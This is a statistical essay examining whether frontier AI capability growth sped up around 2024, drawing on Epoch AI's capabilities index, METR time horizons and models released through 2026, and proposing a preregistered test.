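The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score from its results on many benchmarks. It builds on the item response model of Ho and colleagues, which lets analysts compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI.

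Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and of the 5,000 break dates tried, 8 April 2024 fit best. ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, those rates correspond to doubling times of 7.2 and 3.9 months, very close to METR's long-run and recent figures. The match is less impressive because the conversion rate comes from models that both measures cover.

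The 90% bootstrap interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the break is March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The bent line's residual sum of squares is about 41% lower than a single straight line's. That is roughly the reduction needed to keep false alarms to 5% in a series of 17 models, so the evidence for a bend is moderate.

The early scores are uncertain. Four of the 17 record-setters date from December 2021 to March 2022, when the record rose from 104 to 119, and the interval for one of them spans 33 points. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, a newsletter summary, urges caution about scores from before 2023. However, these early scores probably don't create the speed-up. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by only about 4 points a year, so leaving out the earliest models would make the earlier pace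 slower and the speed-up larger.

A constant slope of 8.8 points a year with a single jump of about 7 points at the release of o1 in December 2024 also fits these scores nearly as well as a bend does. The odds in favour of the bend are less than 2 to 1. Later scores are evidence against a jump alone. In an update with scores up to mid-2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had kept improving by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

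The analysts did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve, although Ho and colleagues had warned that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint implies.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested a wider range of curves on four measures:

- ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend the series back to March 2022.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1.
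- A mathematics index built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from MathArena.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code.

The mathematics index also uses an item response model. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

P(correct) = σ(aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The index tracks θ, so a model raises its score more by answering hard questions than by perfecting easy ones.

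Epoch fitted eight curves to each series, where y is the score and t is the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | steady progress |
| Reasoning split | two separate straight lines | a jump and a change of slope between non-reasoning and reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one or two segments, chosen by BIC | a change of slope at any date |
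| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | slow, continuous acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | continuous acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | continuous acceleration |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | rapid acceleration (for METR's series, an exponential of an exponential) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | an infinite score at a finite date |

Epoch restricted the parameters of the five smooth curves in the lower part of the table so that the curves can only accelerate, and did not use them to test for a slowdown.

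Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which scores them on models they have not been fitted to. For METR's series, Epoch first fitted all eight curves to the models released up to January 2024. It then used each curve to predict the horizons of the models released over the next six months, and scored the predictions by their root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. Epoch then expanded the window by one observation and repeated the process. The best curve has the lowest average error over all the windows. The first window ends in June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML.

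Epoch also calculated errors for the next model only and for periods of three, nine and twelve months, but it had chosen six months as the main test in advance. Six months is a fairly short time to tell two growth rates apart. If two trend lines meet at the end of the window, and one doubles every seven months and the other every four, they differ by only 0.64 doublings six months later, which is not much more than the error in a single horizon. Averaging over many windows makes the comparison more reliable, but the windows overlap, and most of the errors are measured on the same few models from 2024 and 2025.

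Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record on release. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, which avoids favouring models that scored well by luck. The other two turned the records into daily series, either by holding the best score constant until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. Interpolation prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

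ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. Across the three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher, and their trend was roughly two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well for each measure, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

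None of the eight candidates was a jump with the same slope before and after, so the study gives better evidence against steady progress than against a level shift. The reasoning split also had the advantage of hindsight, which cross-validation cannot remove. Epoch added it to the list after reasoning models had already turned out to be much better, and a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to draw a second line.

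Epoch checked which curves came close to the best one by removing one model at a time from the series of releases, or a block of 10% of the days from the daily series. A curve joined the best-performing set if it beat the overall best curve in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 or fewer models, it has to do so only once. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test, and membership of the set does not correspond to a confidence level.

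On WeirdML V2, the straight line predicted best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch thinks recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break. The result is a reason to doubt that everything sped up, but it is weak evidence that progress in machine-learning coding under these conditions did not.

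### Reasoning models came after the fitted break

Both estimated breakpoints come before the release of the first reasoning models, which are an obvious candidate for the cause. The forum analysis of METR's series put the median breakpoint in late April 2024, and Epoch's estimate for ECI is 8 April. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September, more than three weeks after even the upper end of Epoch's interval.

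The date of the break is much less certain than these figures suggest. In the same analysis that put ECI's break in April, Epoch AI put the break in METR's series in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. Some of the gap between October and the forum's April date comes from how the two analyses date old models. Epoch's file lists GPT-4o under a version from November 2024 and GPT-3.5 under one from September 2023. By those dates neither model's horizon was a record, so both drop out of the frontier series. A bent line fits the remaining 15 record-setters best with a break in October 2024. If both models are restored at their original release dates, the best break moves to May, but October fits almost as well, with a residual sum of squares about 5% larger.

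The date of the break in ECI is somewhat firmer. Moving it from April to o1-preview's release in September increases the residual sum of squares by about 15%. That amounts to odds of roughly 3 to 1 in favour of April, which isn't enough to rule out September.

The stronger objection is that several non-reasoning models already seem to lie on the faster trend. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 30 minutes on TH1, longer than o1-preview's 22. How quickly non-reasoning models improved depends on the starting point. The horizon doubled every 96 days from GPT-4o to that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but every 240 days from the first GPT-4 to the same model, which is slightly slower than the long-run trend. Among reasoning models, it doubled every 118 days from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5. METR's series is therefore reasonably consistent with non-reasoning models improving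 at the old pace and reasoning models improving faster, provided that GPT-4o was unusually weak for its date.

ECI has the same slow period. In Epoch AI's scores, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. Epoch's figure of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages a year of almost no progress and a year of fast progress. The 11-point gain is not much less than the 14 points a year of the reasoning models. Either non-reasoning models sped up too, or they were catching up after a pause, and the series is too short to tell which.

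The pause was mostly OpenAI's. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 speed-up in ECI appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which show no similar change until late 2025. Epoch's scores support this for the earlier period:

| Developer | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to May 2024) | 2 |
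| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (May 2024 to August 2025) | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus (July 2023 to February 2024) | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 to September 2025) | 13 |

Anthropic's first figure is rough, since the interval for Claude 2 alone spans about 10 points. Even so, the table suggests that the bend in the frontier does not reflect a change at every developer in the spring of 2024. One leading developer's releases improved little for a year and then improved very fast, and reasoning models were a large part of that improvement.

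In another response to the timing problem, forum commenters suggested that developers used reinforcement learning heavily before they marketed any model as a reasoning model, which would explain why the faster trend includes models without long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI does not treat its split as clean, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months.

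Data from OpenAI support the general idea that the gains came after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published in November 2026, gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) found that the loss fell slowly from 2022 to early 2026, with no break in 2024.

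*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the 22-point gain corresponds to 4.4 doublings. METR measured 3.3 doublings between the two models on TH1 and 4.6 on TH1.1.

This is good evidence about where OpenAI's improvement came from, but OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and Cotra and Denain's fit allowed only one break, which it placed at a much larger change in 2026. The loss also can't be used to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of letting a model reason for longer, and it provides no evidence about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model at the centre of the timing problem. Still, the broad explanation that later stages of training became much more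 productive during 2024 fits the dates better than the release of o1-preview alone.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for other kinds of task, using nine existing benchmarks with some estimate of how long the questions take people. The benchmarks covered science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming, computer use and video. METR separately analysed data on Tesla's self-driving software.

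Most public leaderboards give only a model's overall score, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the success curve. In those cases, METR assumed the average steepness from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. When results were available for separate groups of questions, such as easy, medium and hard, METR estimated both. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

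On software, mathematics and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for mock versions of the AIME mathematics contest. METR did not use a time horizon for video benchmarks because longer videos were barely harder for the models.

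These results make METR's four-month doubling time for software look typical for 2024 and 2025, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the pace had changed. METR calculated only one average rate per benchmark, using the dates on which a smoothed trend entered and left the benchmark's range of task lengths. Some series also start too late to compare earlier and later rates. The earliest model in the data for LiveCodeBench, the competitive programming benchmark, is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

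METR found that all the trends were consistent with exponential or slightly superexponential growth. None had clearly slowed, which is evidence against a general levelling-off by mid-2025 but fits either a steady pace or a recent speed-up.

The growth rates are also rough. METR tested its shortcut for estimating time horizons from overall scores on mathematics, science and programming questions, and it gave steeper growth than the detailed data in all three fields. On LiveCodeBench, success rates fall much more sharply with task length than the shortcut assumes, so it turned slightly better scores into much longer horizons. METR adds that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make fast growth look more common than it is.

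### Why agreement between the measures counts for less than it seems

Three of Epoch AI's four measures sped up, but they are not independent. Epoch's component list shows that ECI includes METR's time horizons, WeirdML V2 and the main benchmarks in the mathematics index. ECI combines 59 benchmarks, so METR's results alone could hardly change its trend, but the overlap guarantees some agreement between the measures.

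The measures also share their models and release dates. If OpenAI had released o1 three months later, progress in late 2024 would have looked slower on every measure at once. A model that is unusually good for its date lifts all the series, and so does a weak one, such as GPT-4o, that makes the following months look fast. If the errors in m estimated slopes all have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of

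m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With three measures and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5 independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.15, barely more than one measure alone. No one has published the actual correlation, but with so many models in common it is probably high.

The other measures are more useful for checking for errors specific to METR. ECI's scale does not depend on how long tasks take people, and the mathematics index uses neither METR's tasks nor its human times. An acceleration in both makes it unlikely that the whole change in METR's series came from inflated human times for long tasks or from a run of easy tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long.

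They are much weaker evidence that AI improved faster in general. Developers deliberately worked on mathematics and programming, and a computer can check the answers automatically, which suits both fields to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. ECI covers a wider range of tasks, but Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, in which case the index overstates what their models can do. A shift in training towards tasks with checkable answers could therefore have raised METR's horizons, the mathematics index and much of ECI together, without a similar speed-up in other kinds of work.

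## What the models released in 2026 add

Epoch AI's tests and the reanalyses of METR's results relied mostly on models already public when people began to suspect a speed-up. Later models are a fairer test because nobody could have chosen a break date or a curve to fit them. Claude Opus 4.5 is the last model included in METR's January 2026 estimate of an 89-day doubling time since 2024, so it is a natural starting point for predictions.

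### Predictions from Claude Opus 4.5

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. From there, horizons should grow by a factor of 2^(d/213) after d days if they double every seven months, or 2^(d/122) if they double every four months. The table compares both predictions with METR's measurements.

| Model | Released | Seven-month prediction | Four-month prediction | Measured |
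|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.6 h | 5.9 h | 6.6 h (before the March correction) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 6.8 h | 8.1 h | 12 h (interval 5.3 to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 8.2 h | 11.4 h | about 17 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | at most 17 h | at most 42 h | about a work week (on TH2) |

Every measurement on TH1.1 is above both predictions, but this is weaker evidence for the faster pace than it looks. The two predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 differ by only a quarter of a doubling, and both are well inside the uncertainty interval around its measurement. Its measurement alone shifts the odds towards the four-month doubling time by less than a factor of two.

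The starting point, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, is also uncertain. If its true value was 9.5 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 falls exactly on the seven-month line. If it was 11 hours, Claude Mythos Preview does. Both values are inside METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which extends to about 12 hours. A single measurement that was too low by chance in November 2025 could therefore make both later models appear to be ahead of the line.

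The figure for Claude Mythos Preview deserves little weight. METR added the model to its results page on 8 May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR also tested an early version, which must have existed for some time before the release, so dating the result to April makes growth look slightly slower than it was.

The new models are more useful for testing whether growth jumped once, at o3 in April 2025, and then went back to its old pace. On TH1.1, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes. If horizons had doubled every seven months from there, they would have reached 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Doubling every four months would have given 10.8 and 15.3 hours. The measured horizons are 12 and about 17 hours, much closer to the four-month predictions, and the seven-month prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 is right at the bottom of the interval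 around that model's measurement. The odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of the four-month pace if o3's horizon is exact, or about 3 to 1 if it has an independent error of half a doubling. This is better evidence against a single jump at o3 than anything available at the end of 2025, though it isn't decisive.

Time horizons for models from the rest of the year could have distinguished between the predictions much more clearly, but METR published few of them. Between February and May it added five models released in 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos Preview. By September it had added no others, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without time horizons. That month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to show how much the model might speed up AI research, but five tasks are far too few to estimate a time horizon.

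### Forecasts made before the results

On 14 January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By 5 March she thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, so reaching 24 would take only one more doubling in almost 11 months, slower than even the long-run trend.

Cotra found the results on individual tasks more persuasive than the 12-hour time horizon, which she did not take literally. METR's dataset had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. But those projects had unusually exact specifications, so Cotra treated them as easier for AI than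 METR's tasks of the same length.

Cotra now guessed that agents would reach a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's. Starting from 12 hours in early February, the horizon would reach about 35 hours at the end of December if it doubled every seven months, and about 78 hours if it doubled every four. It would have to double every 3.5 months to reach 100 hours. Cotra also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check her guess.

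In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov forecast an even steeper curve. Using METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, 14.5 hours, akimakimov fitted superexponential growth with a doubling time that was then about 77 days and still shrinking. On that curve, the horizon would pass 60 hours in July 2026.

By late November the best public model seems to have been well short of both 60 and 100 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, though her 80th percentile was close. Her March guess was more than double the actual horizon, with under six weeks of the year left. The superexponential forecast was off by at least four months, partly because METR's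 correction in March cut its starting value from 14.5 hours to 12.

These comparisons mix two suites, since the forecasters had TH1.1 in mind and the November result comes from TH2. They are still a useful check on how much to infer from one new model. The doubling time between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 was only 49 days by METR's first estimates, but growth over the next nine months was much slower.

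### The 3.6-month estimate on TH2

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is 3.3 doublings per year, with an interval of 2.4 to 5.7. A doubling time of seven months, or 1.7 doublings per year, is clearly outside this interval. To include it, the lower bound would have to be almost twice as far from the estimate. METR's earlier intervals left out the uncertainty that comes from having few models, and if this one does too, the true margin is smaller.

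Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the tasks added to the suite behind the estimate include some estimated to take people far longer than the original tasks, and some that are more open-ended. Most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 already lacked measured human times, and hiring people to spend a week or more on one task is much harder than hiring them for an afternoon.

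Errors in these long times can greatly change the doubling time measured over one year, but they matter much less over several. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the doubling time since Claude Opus 4.5 is at most 4.1 months, because GPT-6 Astra came out no later than the update. But if people need only half the estimated time for week-long tasks, and the estimates for five-hour tasks are correct, that limit rises to 6.2 months. If the estimates for week-long tasks are 2.3 times too high, it rises to seven months.

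The same error has little effect on a comparison that starts with the first GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. From GPT-4 to a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, the doubling time is at most 4.7 months, or 5.3 if the horizon was really 20 hours. This comparison also avoids starting from GPT-4o, which was weak for its release date. Joining two suites is imprecise, but the estimated times for week-long tasks would have to be almost nine times too long for the doubling time to be seven months.

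Horizons might also start to grow faster on very long tasks even if the models don't improve any faster. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding the cause of a failed test, is almost impossible to split among several people, whereas a month-long project can usually be broken into smaller pieces. If an agent can reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, it may be able to complete a project of any size one piece at a time. Each doubling of human time would then add less difficulty than the last. A colleague of hers proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which grows more slowly when people can divide the work. Cotra thinks that splitting up projects probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough may itself take two months. There is no clear sign of this effect so far, since the doubling time of 3.6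 months is slightly longer than the 89 days (2.9 months) that METR found on TH1.1 for models since 2024.

### What excluding seven months says about 2024 and 2025

What the 2026 models show about earlier years depends on where the fitted line begins. A line through only the newest models measures the current pace. It would look the same whether growth sped up in 2024 or horizons kept doubling every seven months until late 2025 and growth sped up then.

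A line fitted only to models from 2024 onward can't establish that the pace changed in 2024 either, because a later speed-up alone could produce the November estimate. Suppose many evenly spaced models came out between January 2024 and November 2026, and horizons doubled every seven months until October 2025. The slope before October 2025 would get about two thirds of the weight in the fitted line, and the later slope about one third. If horizons doubled every three months after October 2025, the fitted line would have a doubling time of 4.9 months, the upper end of METR's interval. If they doubled every 1.8 months, the line would have a doubling time of 3.6 months.

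That history is very unlikely, because horizons on TH1.1 had already doubled every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But this evidence comes from the same small group of older models and is subject to all the errors they share.

The 2026 results are evidence that the fast pace lasted. The November estimate matches the tenfold yearly growth in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A temporary burst that ended in 2025 now looks unlikely, although one that ends in 2027 would still fit the results.

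Most of the evidence is about work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America, METR also gave models tasks that require judgment, which developers can't easily train models to do with reinforcement learning. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend overstates progress on real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs on research tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. A constant gap would not affect the slope, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated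 horizons from June to October 2026. That period is short, and the comparison uses horizons inferred from ECI rather than measured directly by METR. Still, the slower growth is a good reason not to assume that the faster trend on METR's tasks applies to research work in general.

### A second speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a later change. Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the main finding, that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

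The baseline for this comparison is almost exactly the period of the supposed first speed-up, so METR's finding doesn't test whether progress accelerated in 2024. It implies that progress at Anthropic has accelerated again, from an already fast pace. On METR's graph, the recent trend for Anthropic's models is about 29 points a year on an ECI-style score. Half of that, about 14.5 points, is close to the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI found for the whole frontier after April 2024.

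Outsiders can check only part of the case because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the full version would not necessarily be more conclusive.

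Mowshowitz says that, with only the public models, one could argue that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Unreleased models make that harder to argue. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph in several ways and found that a mixture also fits well. In this version, scores jump at Claude Mythos Preview and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. If the faster slope begins ten weeks later, to allow time for a better model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the rate only recently.

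The graph also contains less independent information than the number of models on it suggests. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The scores within these pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay also says the error bars are wide enough that the whole change could be noise that happens to match what people expected. That seems too pessimistic, because METR's interval excludes a constant pace. But if METR chose October 2025 only after seeing the scores, the interval is too narrow for the same reason as in the tests for a break in 2024.

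METR thinks most of the second speed-up probably comes from AI systems doing AI research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One Anthropic researcher whom METR quotes preferred a different explanation, which is redacted in the published text except that it is a factor other than AI. If METR is right, the second speed-up has a different cause from the main one proposed for 2024, the spread of reinforcement learning, so confirming the second speed-up would add little support for the first.

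If the pace of ECI growth doubled, the change should be easy to see in time horizons. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, 29 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of 2.1 months, at the very bottom of the TH2 interval. The central estimate of 3.6 months corresponds to about 17 points a year, hardly faster than the frontier's pace in 2024 and 2025. Part of the gap may exist because METR's assessment includes unreleased models and covers only one developer. The conversion rate may also have changed, since Epoch AI derived it from older models.

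Other measures of progress in 2026 disagree in a similar way. The pretraining losses OpenAI published show a sharp improvement during the year, but ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, show no matching break in their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation, which METR published on 5 December in a note that had less review than its usual reports. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, so a model can become much better at predicting text without an equal gain on benchmarks where it can reason at length.

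## What data would confirm or refute the acceleration

METR's latest interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, already excludes seven months. It is still uncertain whether the pace changed in 2024 or later, whether the faster pace is steady, and whether it would appear on tasks that METR did not choose. Data from new models will mostly help determine whether the faster pace is steady. The other two questions depend on testing old models, some of which developers have withdrawn.

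### What each account predicts

Suppose the frontier horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, roughly the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

| Doubling time from then on | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 130 h | 430 h |
| Four months | 320 h | 2,600 h |
| Four months at first, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 420 h | 17,000 h |

If the trend has not changed since 2019, recent models are above the trend line by luck, and later models should be closer to it. We should then expect an even shorter horizon than the one in the first row. A horizon of 130 hours or more in November 2027 would be strong evidence against an unchanged trend.

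If horizons jumped only once, they should then grow at their old rate, as in the first row. This explanation is wrong if horizons keep doubling every four months for models released well after the jump. But the jump's date must be named beforehand for this to be a test, because a new jump can always explain the newest model. *METR Time Horizons* comes close to naming a date for the end of a temporary burst, by predicting slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If horizons still double every four months throughout 2028, that prediction was wrong.

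Growth could turn out slower or faster than a steady four-month doubling time predicts, but a faster-than-expected year would be hard to interpret because the steady and shrinking curves are only 0.4 doublings apart in November 2027, less than the error in a single horizon estimate. Two successive periods with the same doubling time, each long enough to measure it, would count against a shrinking doubling time.

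An average doubling time over one period can't show whether the doubling time shrank during it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days and gave a 10 to 15% chance that superexponential growth would halve it to about 85 days before AIs could do month-long tasks 80% of the time. (Greenblatt put the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's probability at about 35%.) METR's TH1.1 estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days. Growth with a constant doubling time could therefore have come within a few days of Greenblatt's threshold.

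A commenter on Greenblatt's post agreed that each doubling may be easier than the last, but argued that the doubling time can't shrink for long because reinforcement learning gets slower as tasks get longer. If a model is learning tasks that take people eight months, a single attempt might take longer than a two-month doubling time. This depends on how much faster than people the AI works, so it is a reason for doubt rather than a firm limit.

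### How many models, and over how long

The number of models needed to confirm or refute the acceleration depends on how much their horizons scatter around the trend. A line through METR's TH1.1 horizons for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 has a scatter of 0.47 doublings. Adding the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 raises the scatter to nearly one doubling. The six TH1 models from 2024 and early 2025 had a scatter of about a quarter of a doubling. Half a doubling is a reasonable central value.

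The next table gives the smallest series with at least a 90% chance of telling the two trends apart at the 5% significance level, assuming one frontier model every two months and independent errors. In the last column, each doubling on the curve with shrinking doubling times takes 10% less time than the last, and the test has to rule out every steady trend, whatever its slope.

| Scatter, in doublings | Four months or seven | Steady four months or shrinking |
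|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 models, 12 months | 13 models, 24 months |
| 0.5 | 10 models, 18 months | 15 models, 28 months |
| 1 | 15 models, 28 months | 17 models, 32 months |

With the central value for scatter, detecting a shrinking doubling time takes five more models and ten more months. Less scatter helps little, because the curve for a shrinking doubling time stays close to a straight line for most of two years and then rises steeply. The rate of shrinkage matters more. If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the last, the test needs about 21 models over 40 months.

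These figures are optimistic because they leave out the error that models share by taking the same test. METR resampled tasks and runs to get its interval for the TH1.1 doubling time since 2023, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.29 doublings per year. Adding that to the ten-model case lowers the chance of success from 92% to about 75%. This part of the error can be reduced with a second set of tasks, but not with more models.

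A larger problem is that the horizon would outgrow the available tasks before enough months of data had accumulated. If it starts at 40 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches about 900 hours after 18 months, which is more than five months of full-time work, and about two and a half working years after 28 months. No one is likely to time several professionals on tasks that long. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their update that capabilities are already "getting harder to measure".

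Switching to the 80% horizon would help for a while. It has been roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, so at a four-month doubling time it reaches any given length about nine months later. METR reports very similar trends at the two success rates. But the 80% horizon depends more on occasional failures at easy tasks and on the choice of curve.

### A test fixed in advance

It is too late to choose a test for a break in 2024 before seeing the models, but analysts can still choose one before anyone measures those models on new tasks. The new tasks would replace the errors that come from METR's tasks with different ones, although the release dates and the models' actual abilities would stay the same.

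The series could include the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as in one of Epoch AI's versions. Each developer should get its own starting level, so that a lasting gap between developers doesn't add scatter. The series could run from March 2022, when GPT-3.5 came out, to September 2025. Ending there would exclude a second speed-up that METR found at Anthropic from October 2025, which would otherwise steepen the later slope even if growth had not sped up in 2024.

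A window from 1 March to 31 October 2024 covers the published estimates of when the break occurred. The forum analysis *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* put the median in late April, and one commenter thought the plot allowed a date as late as the middle of the year. Another forum post, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, puts the best break in March for the 50% horizon and in April for the 80% horizon. It also finds that a quadratic fits the logarithm of the horizon much better than a straight line, so a gradual speed-up is possible. Epoch AI's estimate for METR's series was October.

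Requiring the result to hold at every date in that window is simpler than picking the best date, which would need a stricter threshold. Only a few cases need checking, because moving the date can change the result only when it passes a model's release.

The suite should contain none of METR's existing tasks, and its builders should settle the tasks and how long each one takes humans before running any model. METR says it updated its task pool without rigid selection criteria, which makes it hard to tell a change in the models from a change in the tasks. The horizons could come from logistic curves with the same steepness for every model. Of the versions compared in METR's March note, this one best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

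The main statistic would be the later slope minus the earlier one, with a separate line for each period. Separate lines allow a jump at the break without counting it as a steeper slope. The 95% interval should come from resampling both the models and the tasks. A change from seven months to four is 1.29 doublings per year, so the possible results are as follows:

- If the interval lies above zero, and the interval for the later slope also lies above 1.7 doublings per year (the seven-month pace), growth sped up.
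- If the interval for the change lies below 1.29, the data refute a speed-up as large as the one from seven months to four.
- If the interval for the change includes both zero and 1.29, the test decides nothing.

An interval entirely between zero and 1.29 would mean a real but smaller speed-up, provided the later slope also passes its test. The later slope must pass too because horizons barely grew between the first GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a return to the usual pace of doubling every seven months would otherwise count as an acceleration.

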